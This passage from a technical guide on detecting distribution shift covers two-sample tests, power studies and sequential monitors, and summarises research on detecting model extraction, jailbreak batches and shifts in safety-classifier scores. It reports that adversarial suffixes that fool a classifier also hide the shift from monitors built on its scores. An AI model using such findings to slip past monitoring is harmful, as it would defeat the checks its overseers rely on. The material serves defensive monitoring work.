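Rabanser and colleagues compared most of these options on MNIST, whose images of digits have 784 pixels, and CIFAR-10, whose photographs have 3,072 pixel values. They left some images unchanged and altered others by adding noise, by rotating, moving or enlarging them, or by making *adversarial* changes, which are small alterations to the pixels that fool a classifier. They also tested removing images of the digit zero, or of the corresponding class in CIFAR-10. Most shifts affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. The deployment samples ranged from 10 to 10,000 images, but the kernel tests used at most 1,000 because of the computation they required.

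For each representation, one method tested every coordinate separately with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and applied a Bonferroni correction. The other tested all coordinates together with MMD. These are the shares of shifted samples in which each combination rejected at the 5% level:

| Representation | Numbers per image | Separate tests, 100 images | Separate tests, 1,000 images | MMD, 100 images | MMD, 1,000 images |
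|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 784 or 3,072 | 36% | 54% | 28% | 55% |
| Principal components | 32 | 36% | 54% | 38% | 55% |
| Random projections | 32 | 27% | 55% | 31% | 54% |
| Trained autoencoder | 32 | 38% | 55% | 38% | 59% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 32 | 33% | 56% | 43% | 61% |
| Classifier's output probabilities | 10 | 47% | 70% | 35% | 50% |

Separate tests on the output probabilities did best. This surprised Rabanser and colleagues because many of the shifts were not label shifts, and because they had expected the Bonferroni correction to weaken the tests more. With the other representations, the separate tests and MMD performed about equally well at 1,000 images.

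Output probabilities gave the best result with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the worst with the distance-based test. A likely reason is that most of these probabilities are very close to 0 or 1. If the classifier's confidence falls from 0.999 to 0.99 on many images, the order of the values changes a lot, which the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect, but the distances between the images hardly change.

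The confidences contain much of the information. When the tests used only the predicted category, the detection rate with 1,000 images fell from 70% to 46%. A classifier test based on accuracy had a detection rate of only 21% with 100 images and 51% with 1,000.

Dimensionality reduction helped MMD less than the theory for independent coordinates suggests. With 1,000 images, MMD rejected 55% of the time on raw pixels, and the best representation raised that by only six percentage points. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated (32 components explain about 80% of the variance in CIFAR-10), so the effective number of dimensions was far below 3,072 even before reduction.

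The percentages average over very different shifts, so none of them is the power against a particular shift. With output probabilities and 1,000 images, the separate tests detected 10% of the faintest noise shifts, 40% of the removals and 83% of the adversarial changes. Each figure comes from only five random splits of the data. The tests also rejected the hypothesis that the official MNIST training and test sets have the same distribution, with no artificial shift applied. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, and a direct comparison of the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

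### Testing coordinates separately or together

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), Pullu, Arslan and colleagues at Trendyol, a Turkish online marketplace, repeated part of the experiment. They ran separate tests on raw pixels and on random projections, as well as MMD. Their detection rates differed from the published ones by an average of 3.0 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on the method. The largest gaps, about 14 points, were for random projections. They did not repeat the tests on output probabilities, which gave the original study's best-known result.

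Their breakdown by type of shift shows that tests on raw pixels can miss adversarial changes. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images, both kinds of separate test detected none of these changes, and MMD detected 7%. Adversarial changes hardly alter the distribution of any one pixel, but they do alter the classifier's outputs, which is why tests on those outputs detected most of them in the original study.

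Pullu and colleagues argue that monitoring systems rely too much on *marginal* tests, which compare one coordinate at a time, and should test the *joint* distribution of all coordinates. They used 20 artificial data streams whose records contain features and a category. The features keep their distribution while the rule linking them to the category changes. MMD and the projection-based tests detected the change in every stream. Testing the same columns one at a time detected it in streams from only three of the five families.

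This result depends on having the category in the data. Pullu and colleagues acknowledge that the joint tests may have detected a change in how common each category was, a change in its relation to the features, or both, and they did not run the tests that would distinguish these explanations. They also suggest adding a system's predictions to the data when true outcomes are unavailable. This can make a shift in the inputs easier to detect, but it cannot reveal a pure concept shift, because an unchanged system gives the same predictions for the same inputs.

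The choice between marginal and joint tests also depends on the representation. In the earlier example, where the correlation between two coordinates rises from 0 to 0.9, separate tests on the coordinates have no power. But if each coordinate has variance 1, their sum divided by √2 has a variance that rises from 1 to 1.9, and a test on that one number would detect the change easily. Random projections, principal components and classifier outputs all combine many original coordinates. This helps to reconcile the two studies, because a marginal test on a good representation can test the joint distribution of the raw inputs.

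Pullu and colleagues then used a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol's recommendation system. They kept 11 columns, including an artificial label, changed some of the labels, and compared 50 successive blocks of about 2.75 million rows with a fixed reference. To make MMD practical to compute, they used *random Fourier features*, which replace the kernel with products of random waves (here 200), so that computing time grows in proportion to the number of rows.

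| Test | Alarms in altered blocks | Alarms in unaltered blocks |
|---|---|---|
| MMD with random Fourier features, 5–10% of labels changed | 80% | 3% |
| The same test, 0.3–0.6% of labels changed | 0% | 3% |
| Separate tests on each column, all scenarios | 100% | 100% |

The MMD threshold came from 29 unaltered blocks in one of the scenarios, so the 3% was measured partly on the data used to set that threshold. The separate tests failed because of two columns of identification numbers, whose values differed between the reference and every block, whether or not the labels had been changed. The gap between the cumulative distributions was about 0.20 for these columns and 0.06 for the changed labels. The gap in the identification numbers may have arisen because the rows in each sample were the first in a table or block, not randomly drawn.

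Choosing which columns to include is itself a choice of representation. Customer numbers, timestamps and session codes will differ between almost any two periods, and a sensitive test will keep detecting those differences. Joint tests have this problem too. Exact MMD, which was too slow to run on more than 3,000 rows per sample, raised alarms in 98% of the unaltered blocks.

### Images from above and scenes from the road

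Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested hidden states on a naturally occurring shift. They trained three image classifiers on RESISC45, a collection of overhead pictures of places such as beaches and airports, and used two other collections with matching categories as deployment data. The shift lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, the smallest network, from 98.2% to 84.4% on one collection and from 97.5% to 88.2% on the other.

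The monitors received the numbers that each network computes just before its final layer, 512 per image for ResNet-18. Almansour and Tonguz ran four tests from each of two open-source libraries, Alibi Detect and NannyML, on batches of 16, 32 and 64 images. Detection generally improved with batch size, but the methods differed widely. The Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, detected the shift consistently even with 16 images, while a test based on the Hellinger distance needed larger batches. The ranking of the methods changed with the network and the dataset. The detection rate counts only shifted batches, so a monitor that raised an alarm for every batch would score 100%. Anyone choosing a tool therefore also needs to know how often each one raises false alarms on unshifted batches.

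They also ran six detectors from a third library, PyTorch-OOD, on one image at a time. The AUROCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.77, which is too low to judge single images reliably but can be high enough to judge a batch. The simplest detector, which uses only the classifier's highest output probability, had an AUROC of 0.724. If its scores followed two normal distributions of equal variance, a test comparing the average score of 16 new images with that of a large reference sample would have a power of about 96% at the 5% level.

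Road scenes need more preparation, because the number of vehicles varies from moment to moment. Lu and colleagues worked with about 177,000 recordings, each 10 to 15 seconds long, of another vehicle cutting in front of a self-driving car. A recording can contain the positions, speeds and sizes of up to 128 road users at 15 moments, or roughly 15,000 numbers. A neural network compressed each recording into 64 numbers. A second network took those 64 numbers as input and produced a reconstruction of the movements and predictions of quantities such as the time to a collision.

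A classifier trained on these 64 numbers distinguished two weeks in the same region with 53.3% accuracy, and two regions in the same week with 66.5% accuracy. The total variation distances are therefore at least about 0.07 and 0.33. The software version was the same throughout, so a software update could not explain the difference. The regional difference was larger with all six families of classifier, from logistic regression to random forests.

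Lu and colleagues also varied the size of the representation. With 10, 64 or 128 numbers per recording, the accuracy in one comparison stayed between 54% and 56%, and the test rejected every time. But the kinds of scene they identified as responsible depended heavily on the size. With 64 numbers, they found coherent groups, such as more U-turns or more large vehicles cutting in. With 10, they found fragments that hardly overlapped with those groups, and with 128 they found no groups at all. This shows that a representation can be good enough for detecting a shift and still be unreliable for explaining it. It doesn't show that the 64-number groups are correct, because Lu and colleagues treat that version as the standard.

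This representation also assumes that the changes that matter will show up in movements, vehicle types or road layout, which are the test's only inputs. The test would miss a change in lighting that left everyone's movements the same, even if it made the car's cameras less reliable.

### Prompts

Most of these comparisons use images or tables. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measures shift in language model prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. It takes the first message of each English conversation and compares two sets of 1,000 prompts in each of 192 settings, which cover different months, groups of users and places.

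One of their measures is MAUVE, which computes an embedding for each prompt, clusters the embeddings, and compares how often each cluster occurs in the two samples. A value near 1 means the samples are very similar, and a value near 0 means they hardly overlap. It averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts and 0.05 between places such as California and Tokyo. The lower average may partly reflect a few heavy users in each place, since 1,000 prompts could come from far fewer people.

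These measures don't provide p-values, so they aren't tests on their own. A team could turn MAUVE into a test by using 1 − MAUVE as the statistic T and shuffling users between the samples, keeping each user's prompts together. If the team clusters the pooled prompts without using their sample labels, the clusters stay the same in every shuffle, and the team only has to recount how many prompts from each sample fall in each cluster.

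Clustering reduces an embedding of hundreds or thousands of numbers to a single category, but 1,000 prompts may still be too few to detect a change. Suppose prompts are sampled independently from 50 equally common clusters, and one cluster then grows from 2% to 4% of prompts while the others shrink slightly. A χ² test on the cluster counts would detect this about 17% of the time with 1,000 prompts per sample, and more than 99% of the time with 10,000.

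A large sample won't help a test detect changes that the embedding doesn't capture. For the pharmacy, it would be sensible to test the embeddings, the assistant's own hidden states, and a few plain measurements such as message length, language and the share of messages with attachments, dividing the significance level among the three tests. The plain measurements take almost no effort to compute. They would also reveal a fault like the truncated encoder, because message lengths would keep varying while the embeddings stayed the same.

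## Measuring the test's power and monitoring live traffic

If the pharmacy's weekly test does not reject, the messages may still match the evaluation data, or the test may have been too weak to detect a change. To interpret the result, the team needs to know which changes the test would have detected. Power formulas that assume normally distributed data are only a rough guide, because real messages pass through an encoder and often come from customers who write several times. The team can measure power directly by adding shifts of known size to old data.

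### Planting a known shift

1. Set aside logged messages that played no part in training the representation, choosing the kernel or setting the threshold.
2. Split them at random into two halves. Draw a reference sample from one half and a mock deployment sample from the other, both as large as in the real test.
3. Change the mock sample by a known amount ε, for example by replacing a share ε of its messages with dose questions.
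4. Run the whole pipeline, from the raw text to the p-value, and record whether it rejects.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times for each of several values of ε, including zero.
6. Report the smallest ε that the pipeline detects in 80% of the runs.

Each run needs a fresh split, because reusing one split would carry any accidental difference between its halves into every run. All of a customer's messages should go into the same half. The test should reject in about 5% of the runs with ε = 0, and a much higher rate suggests a fault in the pipeline. With 400 runs, a measured power of 80% has a standard error of two percentage points.

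Suppose the monitor compares the share of dose questions in two samples of 1,000 independent messages, and the true share in the logs is 10%. By a normal approximation, the study should find roughly this:

| Messages replaced with dose questions | Share of dose questions | Power at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 5% |
| 2.2% | 12% | 30% |
| 4.4% | 14% | 79% |
| 6.7% | 16% | 98% |

When the weekly test does not reject, the team can add that it would have rejected four times out of five if dose questions had risen to about 14%, which is much more informative than "no drift detected" alone.

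The figure applies only to this kind of shift, so a change of language or a new way of phrasing questions has to be planted and measured separately. The planted messages also have to look like real ones. If a language model writes the extra dose questions, the pipeline may detect the model's tidy punctuation, and the study would then overstate the test's power.

### Seven changes, each with one setting

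Grossi and colleagues used planted shifts to compare two-sample tests for checking the output of generative models in physics. They changed the reference data in seven ways, each controlled by a single number ε. For example, they moved each coordinate's mean by a random amount of up to ε, or widened each coordinate by a random factor of up to 1 + ε. They also weakened correlations by independently shuffling a share ε of each coordinate's values, which leaves every coordinate's own distribution unchanged.

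For the artificial data, they set each test's threshold from 10,000 pairs of unshifted samples. They then ran 100 tests at a given ε, compared the average statistic with the threshold, and kept halving the search range for ε until the two agreed. At that ε, roughly half of the runs exceed the threshold, so the power is about 50%. They also give the ε at which the average lies one standard deviation above the threshold, where the power is about 84%. The ε for the usual 80% power is therefore near the upper end of their published ranges.

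The tests included MMD and several methods that work with one variable at a time. A *sliced* test projects the data onto random lines, computes a one-variable statistic on each line and averages the results. For the sliced Wasserstein test, that statistic is the area between the two cumulative distributions. Another test averages the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic over the original coordinates. The Fréchet Gaussian distance compares only means and covariances.

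These are the values of ε at about 50% power and a level of 5%, for correlated bell curves in 20 dimensions with 50,000 points per sample:

| Change | Average Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Sliced Wasserstein | Fréchet Gaussian distance | MMD | Ideal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted means | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.0056 |
| Wider coordinates | 0.029 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.0015 |
| Weaker correlations | not detected | 0.028 | 0.0048 | 0.031 | not available |
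| Added random noise | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.74 | not available |
| Time for the 10,000 unshifted runs | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 64 minutes | 3.8 hours | not available |

For shifted means, the sliced Wasserstein test did as well as MMD in a small fraction of the time. At about 84% power, its ε rises from 0.049 to 0.071. The ideal test could detect a shift about one ninth as large as the other tests could.

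The MMD column comes from a polynomial kernel that compares only the first four moments of the distributions. Grossi and colleagues chose this kernel because it has no width to tune, and they did not test a Gaussian kernel.

When the experiment was repeated in 5 and 100 dimensions, with 10,000 to 100,000 points per sample, all the practical tests remained about equally sensitive to shifted means in correlated normal distributions. But this shift moves every coordinate, so the result is weak evidence of how well the tests detect a shift confined to a few of the 100 coordinates.

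The ranking also depended on the reference data. When the data came from a mixture of five bell curves in 20 dimensions, the average Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected shifts in the means of about 0.005, while the other practical tests could detect only shifts of 0.036 to 0.058. A team should therefore compare tests on its own logs, with known shifts added, before choosing one.

Grossi and colleagues also used 177,252 simulated *jets*, sprays of particles from a collision. They had no formula for this distribution, so they repeatedly shuffled the jets, split them in half and changed one half. With three numbers per jet in their original units, the smallest ε at which the Fréchet distance detected weaker correlations was 0.22. After they standardized each variable, it was 0.006. For MMD, it fell from 0.80 to 0.08. Such a large effect from preprocessing is a good reason to run the whole pipeline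 in a power study and not just the final test.

With 30 particles per jet, described by 90 numbers, the method produced some implausible results. Several variables were bunched so tightly around one value that almost any change separated the samples. The average Kolmogorov–Smirnov test seemed to detect some changes at an ε below 0.00001. Grossi and colleagues did not go beyond 30 particles because this problem would have become worse. Text data can have the same problem. For instance, if nearly all messages have no attachments, adding a tiny random number to every attachment count creates a difference that is easy to detect but would never occur in practice.

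### When only a small share of traffic changes

Many of the shifts that worry a monitoring team affect only a small share of inputs. Let c be the contamination fraction, the share of deployment inputs that come from a new source. If the new source's mean lies Δ standard deviations from the old mean, the overall mean moves by cΔ standard deviations. With 1% contamination and Δ = 2, it moves by 0.02 standard deviations.

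A one-sided test that knows the direction of the shift needs about

2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (cΔ)²

inputs per sample for 80% power at the 5% level. In this case that is 12.4/0.0004, or about 31,000. An undirected test in 1,000 dimensions needs more than half a million. The table uses the squared-difference test from the Gaussian example for the undirected case, and ignores the small increase in variance that contamination causes.

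| Contamination fraction | Movement of the mean | Inputs per sample, direction known | Inputs per sample, direction unknown, 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 310 | 5,800 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 1,200 | 23,000 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 31,000 | 580,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 3.1 million | 58 million |

Detecting a tenth as much contamination requires a hundred times as many inputs. At 1% contamination, the sample must contain 310 inputs from the new source, compared with 31 at 10%. A service that receives 10,000 messages a day would take almost two months to collect 580,000.

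Averages are a poor way to find a small group of unusual inputs. In the example with 1% contamination, the tester could instead count inputs more than 2.5 standard deviations from the old mean in the known direction. About 0.6% of ordinary inputs lie that far out, compared with 31% of those from the new source. Comparing this count between the two samples takes about 10,000 inputs per sample, a third as many as comparing averages.

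A filter that recognises 90% of the new source's inputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary ones would need only about 1,000 inputs to detect the contamination. At low contamination, the choice of representation can therefore matter more than the amount of data. The total variation distance between the evaluation and deployment distributions can't exceed c, the fraction of inputs that come from the new source. With 1% contamination, no classifier can therefore tell deployment inputs from evaluation inputs with more than 50.5% accuracy, even if it recognises every input from the new source.

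*USAD* (2026), on detecting batches that contain manipulated inputs, concludes that no minimum fraction of manipulated inputs for detection applies in every case. The fraction needed depends on the batch size and on how much the manipulation changes the quantity the test measures.

### Finding attacks in batches of prompts

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) measured detection at several contamination fractions. In *model extraction*, someone sends a hosted language model many queries and uses the replies to train a copy. Each query can look like an ordinary request, so the detector embeds a window of 1,500 queries and uses MMD to compare it with earlier harmless traffic. It averages Gaussian kernels of four widths instead of choosing one.

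The threshold comes from harmless traffic alone. The detector compares 1,000 pairs of harmless batches and takes the value that 5% of those comparisons exceed. Across 14 pairs of attack and harmless query sources, it raised these alarms:

| Share of attack queries in the window | Windows with an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

At 5%, only 75 of the 1,500 queries in a window are part of the attack. A competing method, which measures how far queries lie from the harmless average, detected 70.5% of these windows but also raised alarms in 14.2% of harmless windows.

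The false alarm rate of 0.3% is far below the 5% that the threshold was meant to allow, probably because the detector averages each new window's score over 20 comparisons with reference batches. Each score used to set the threshold comes from a single comparison, so it varies more. If Liu, Guo and Dong had calculated both kinds of score the same way, the detector would probably have found more of the windows with 5% contamination, but also raised more false alarms. The harmless traffic was also simpler than a real service's, because most of it came from standard datasets built for particular tasks, such as film reviews or news articles.

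*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies a similar idea to *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Most defences inspect one prompt at a time, and automated attackers can keep revising a prompt until it passes. The paper therefore runs a two-sample test on the model's hidden states for a whole batch of prompts. The test needs an attack-free reference sample but no examples of attacks. It learns from the batch which features of the hidden states separate the two samples.

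On the llama3-jailbreaks dataset, this test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The learned features also separated direct requests from requests wrapped in a larger scaffold of text, both in jailbreaks and in harmless prompts. A harmless increase in scaffolded prompts might therefore change the same features, so a reviewer still has to read the prompts behind an alarm.

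*Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) describes SparKer, an adaptive test for rare inputs. SparKer is a version of the New Physics Learning Machine that replaces the neural network with a handful of Gaussian bumps, which move during training towards regions where the two samples differ. With so few bumps, the test has little freedom to fit noise, and each bump shows where to look for the unusual inputs.

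SparKer gradually narrows the bumps and computes a p-value at several widths. It then averages the largest −ln p and the mean −ln p. If three widths give p-values of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.1, the largest value is 4.6, the mean is 2.8 and the combined statistic is 3.7. The final p-value comes from repeating the procedure on samples without anomalies, which accounts for having tried several widths. Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues report that a few bumps can find significant anomalies in representations with thousands of dimensions. The test assumes that the unusual inputs lie close together in the representation. If a change affects every input a little, a few narrow bumps are poorly suited to finding it.

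### Testing every day

A team that runs a test at the 5% level every day should expect about 18 false alarms a year, even if nothing changes. The chance of at least one in the first two weeks is 51%. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5%, the team could run each daily test at a level of 0.05/365, or about 0.00014. A permutation test then needs at least 7,299 shuffles to reject at that level. To keep 80% power on any given day, a test built for a known direction of shift also needs about 3.2 times as many inputs as at the 5% level.

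The team must also choose how many inputs to test at once. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) describes the trade-off for a detector of manipulated images. Small batches make the result unstable, while large ones make users wait for the batch to fill. If the pharmacy gets 200 messages a day, a window of 1,000 messages takes five days to replace completely.

A *sliding window* avoids some of the delay by adding each new input and dropping the oldest. Successive windows share almost all their inputs, so their results are strongly correlated. Dividing the significance level by the number of windows would still limit false alarms, but it would reduce power far more than necessary.

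The usual alternative is to set the threshold by simulation. The team runs the monitor on many streams of unshifted traffic, each as long as the period the team wants to cover, and records the highest value of the statistic in each stream. If the team sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of these maxima, about 5% of unshifted streams will cause a false alarm. This method accounts for the overlap between windows automatically. It works only if the simulated streams have the same daily cycles and pattern of repeat customers as real traffic, so the team should build them from whole days or weeks of logs.

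### A betting test, message by message

Richter and colleagues built a betting test for model outputs that stays valid no matter when the tester stops, and the same idea works for a stream of inputs.

Suppose 10% of the pharmacy's messages are normally dose questions, and the team wants to know quickly if the share rises to 20%. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. Let x be 1 for a dose question and 0 for any other message. After each message, the monitor multiplies its wealth by

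1 + λ(x − 0.10).

With λ = 1.11, a dose question doubles the wealth, and any other message multiplies it by 0.889. These are the ratios of the probabilities under the two shares, 0.20/0.10 and 0.80/0.90. At the 5% level, the monitor again raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20:

| Message | Dose question? | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 2.0 |
| 2 | no | 1.8 |
| 3 | no | 1.6 |
| 4 | yes | 3.2 |
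| 5 | yes | 6.3 |
| 6 | no | 5.6 |
| 7 | yes | 11.2 |
| 8 | yes | 22.5, alarm |

If the share is still 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.889 = 1, so the monitor's wealth doesn't grow on average. Its average wealth when it stops is at most 1, whatever the stopping rule. The probability that its wealth ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, however long the monitor runs. This result is called *Ville's inequality*.

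If the share rises to 20%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.044 per message on average, so an alarm takes roughly 70 messages. If it rises to only 14%, the bet is too large and the wealth tends to shrink. A bet designed for 14% would use multipliers of 1.4 and 0.956 and take about 370 messages to raise an alarm. The monitor can also adjust λ, but only using earlier messages, because the guarantee would fail if λ depended on the message being bet on.

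A long quiet period makes the monitor slow to raise an alarm. After 1,000 messages with a share of 10%, its wealth has typically fallen to about 10⁻¹⁶. If the share then rises to 20%, the wealth takes about 900 more messages to reach 20. One remedy is to divide the initial wealth into 365 parts and start a new bet with one part each day. The total still has an average of at most 1, so the guarantee holds for the year. To cause an alarm on its own, the newest bet has to grow by a factor of 7,300, which takes about 200 messages at a share of 20%.

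The guarantee also requires that the expected share is known and that every message has that probability regardless of earlier messages. The second condition fails when customers send several dose questions in a row. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) simulated what happens when the monitor has to estimate the expected value from old data. Over streams of 500 inputs, the false alarm rate was 0.0–0.8% with the true value, 1.0–4.5% with an estimate from 500 old inputs, and 0.2–2.2% with an estimate from 2,000. All these rates are below 5%, but in a longer stream an estimation error has more time to cause a false alarm.

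### Monitoring four safety classifiers

Leong's main experiment tested a sliding-window monitor on four *safety classifiers*, models that estimate how likely a prompt is to be harmful. Two are small versions of the DeBERTa language model, with 86 million parameters each. The others are Meta's Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, and Google's ShieldGemma, with 9 billion.

Each simulated stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The monitor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream. Its threshold was the 97th percentile of the statistic's maximum values in 50 unshifted streams. The 800 runs covered five kinds of shift and 20 random seeds.

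The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every run. Leong counted only 694 of them, or 86.8%, as valid detections. In the others, the monitor had already raised an alarm before the shift began, or it also raised one on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100, valid detections took 39.7 prompts on average. The delays below combine both window sizes:

| Classifier | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Prompts rewritten in Singlish | Public jailbreak prompts | Prompts with adversarial suffixes |
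|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation (also DeBERTa-based) | 35 | 33 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 28 | 28 |

These delays are short because the traffic changed from all harmless to almost entirely harmful, and most harmful prompts get much higher scores. If harmless prompts score near 0 and harmful ones near 1, the gap between the cumulative distributions roughly equals the share of harmful prompts in the window. In one of the DeBERTa experiments, the threshold for a window of 100 was 0.29, so about 29 harmful prompts are enough to reach it. This is close to the measured delay of 28 for paraphrased prompts.

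Some of the planted shifts also had artificial features. In a manually checked sample, about 14–20% of the paraphrased prompts were refusals from the model meant to rewrite them, although removing the identified refusals hardly changed the delays. A fifth kind of shift, not in the table, hid harmful passages in long harmless texts. The software truncated every text to 1,000 characters, so in 200 of the 300 examples the classifiers received only harmless text. The monitor detected these streams too, but mostly because of the harmless text surrounding the passages.

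The false alarm rates ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. Noise in the thresholds could explain much of this spread. Each threshold is the 97th percentile of 50 maxima, so it depends on the second- and third-highest values. By a rough calculation, its true false alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 12%. The measured rates are also not fully independent, because the streams used to set the thresholds overlapped with those used to check them. Each rate is per stream of 500 prompts, so at a service with 100,000 prompts a day, a 2% rate would mean about four false alarms daily.

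More varied harmless traffic made the problem worse. Leong set a threshold on one source of harmless prompts, then ran the DeBERTa monitor on a mixture that also included general conversations, code and creative writing. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

The monitor was also weak at detecting low contamination. In a simulation based on DeBERTa's scores, the version with a window of 100 needed 20% contamination to reach 80% power. At 12%, it detected the shift 55% of the time. When harmful prompts arrive at a low, steady rate, they don't accumulate in a short window, because old ones leave as fast as new ones arrive.

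A *CUSUM* test accumulates evidence across prompts. It keeps a running total of how far each score exceeds the expected score plus a small allowance, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. In the same simulation, it needed about 930 prompts to detect 4% contamination with at least 80% power, and 88 prompts to detect 12%. However, in two runs on the varied harmless traffic, its false alarm rate stayed near 6% in one and rose to 100% in the other. Leong did not find out why, so a team should check CUSUM on its own logs before relying on it.

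Comparisons of monitors can also mislead when the monitors use different numbers of reference scores. In the study, when the contamination fraction rose gradually to 30%, a betting test with 500 reference scores detected all ten streams, while a sliding-window monitor with 100 detected only four. When the sliding-window monitor also used 500, its threshold fell from 0.29 to 0.19, and it detected all ten streams in 72 prompts, compared with 123 for the betting test.

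The most serious failure came from prompts that fooled the classifier. Leong selected 22 harmful prompts with added text that made DeBERTa score them as safe. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs, because most of these prompts scored like harmless ones. Llama Guard was not the target of the added text and gave most of the same prompts high scores, but a monitor on its scores still detected the shift in only 14 of 40 runs. With so few distinct prompts, these counts are not reliable detection rates. But they show why a team should not monitor a safety classifier through its own scores alone, since an attack that fools the classifier can also hide the shift from the monitor.

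## Deciding whether a detected shift matters

A rejection means that the inputs have changed, but the system may be working as well as before. Let M be the set of inputs that it gets wrong. If the right answers stay the same, accuracy falls by

Q(M) − P(M).

Only traffic that moves into or out of M affects accuracy, but a two-sample test can respond to movement anywhere. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) uses this decomposition to show that no monitor based on the inputs alone can track harm perfectly. The fall in accuracy can't exceed the total variation distance between P and Q.

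The pharmacy's assistant has an accuracy of 97.1% when 10% of messages are dose questions and the other 90% are about opening hours. Suppose questions about parking replace all those about opening hours, and the assistant answers them just as well. The total variation distance is 0.9, but accuracy is still 97.1%. Suppose instead that half of the dose questions come to be about children, and the assistant gets only 20% of those right, compared with the usual 80%. The distance is only 0.05, but accuracy falls to 94.1% and the number of wrong answers doubles.

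Both kinds of shift occur in real data. In one of Nguyen and Bergström's datasets, a model predicts from census records whether a person has a high income. An MMD test on batches of 128 shifted records raised an alarm every time, yet the model was 9.4 percentage points more accurate on the shifted records than on the evaluation data. High incomes were rarer among the women in the shifted group, so "low income" was more often the right answer.

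CIFAR-10.1, the collection of photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10, is an example of the opposite, a harmful shift that tests can miss. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, report that a classifier's accuracy fell from 70% on CIFAR-10 to roughly 57% on the new photographs. But when Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, ran standard tests on 50 of these photographs, a classifier test detected the shift 4% of the time and MMD with a deep kernel 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. Tests on larger samples do detect the shift, as in the experiment Gretton described.

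### Finding out what is new

The quickest way to learn about a detected shift is to train a classifier to distinguish deployment inputs from reference inputs, then read the inputs with the highest scores. An input's score s is the estimated probability that it came from deployment, and it should come from a classifier that was not trained on that input. If the two samples are the same size, s/(1 − s) estimates how many times as common such inputs are in deployment as in the reference sample, so a score of 0.9 suggests that they are about nine times as common.

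The team can read the hundred highest-scoring deployment messages, sort them into groups such as "in Polish" or "asks about a child's dose", and count each group in both samples. The lowest-scoring reference messages are also worth reading because they show what customers have stopped asking. The counts should come from messages that were not used to find the groups. Otherwise the team will pick groups that happened to be large in that sample and overestimate the change.

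A high score means only that an input is unusual for the reference sample. The parking questions would all score close to 1, although the assistant handles them well. The team needs labels, either old or new, to find out how the change affects accuracy.

### Estimating accuracy with importance weights

*Importance weighting* reuses the labels from the evaluation. It gives each reference input x the weight

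w(x) = q(x)/p(x),

so that inputs count more if they have become more common. The classifier already supplies an estimate of this ratio, s/(1 − s), which the team multiplies by n/m if the n reference and m deployment inputs differ in number. The estimated accuracy is the total weight of the correctly answered reference inputs divided by the total weight of all of them.

Suppose the evaluation had 100 dose questions, 80 of them answered correctly, and 900 questions about opening hours, 891 of them answered correctly. In deployment, each topic makes up half of the messages:

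| Topic | Share before | Share now | Weight | Total weight | Weight of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses | 10% | 50% | 5 | 500 | 400 |
| Opening hours | 90% | 50% | 0.556 | 500 | 495 |

The estimate is 895/1,000, or 89.5%, and uses no new labels. Its standard error is 2.0 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the original 97.1%, because half of the estimate now depends on 100 dose questions.

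A common way to limit this noise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes choosing the power as a trade-off between correcting the shift and increasing the variance. With a power of ½, the weights here become 2.24 and 0.75. The estimate is steadier, but at 94.2% it is almost five points too high.

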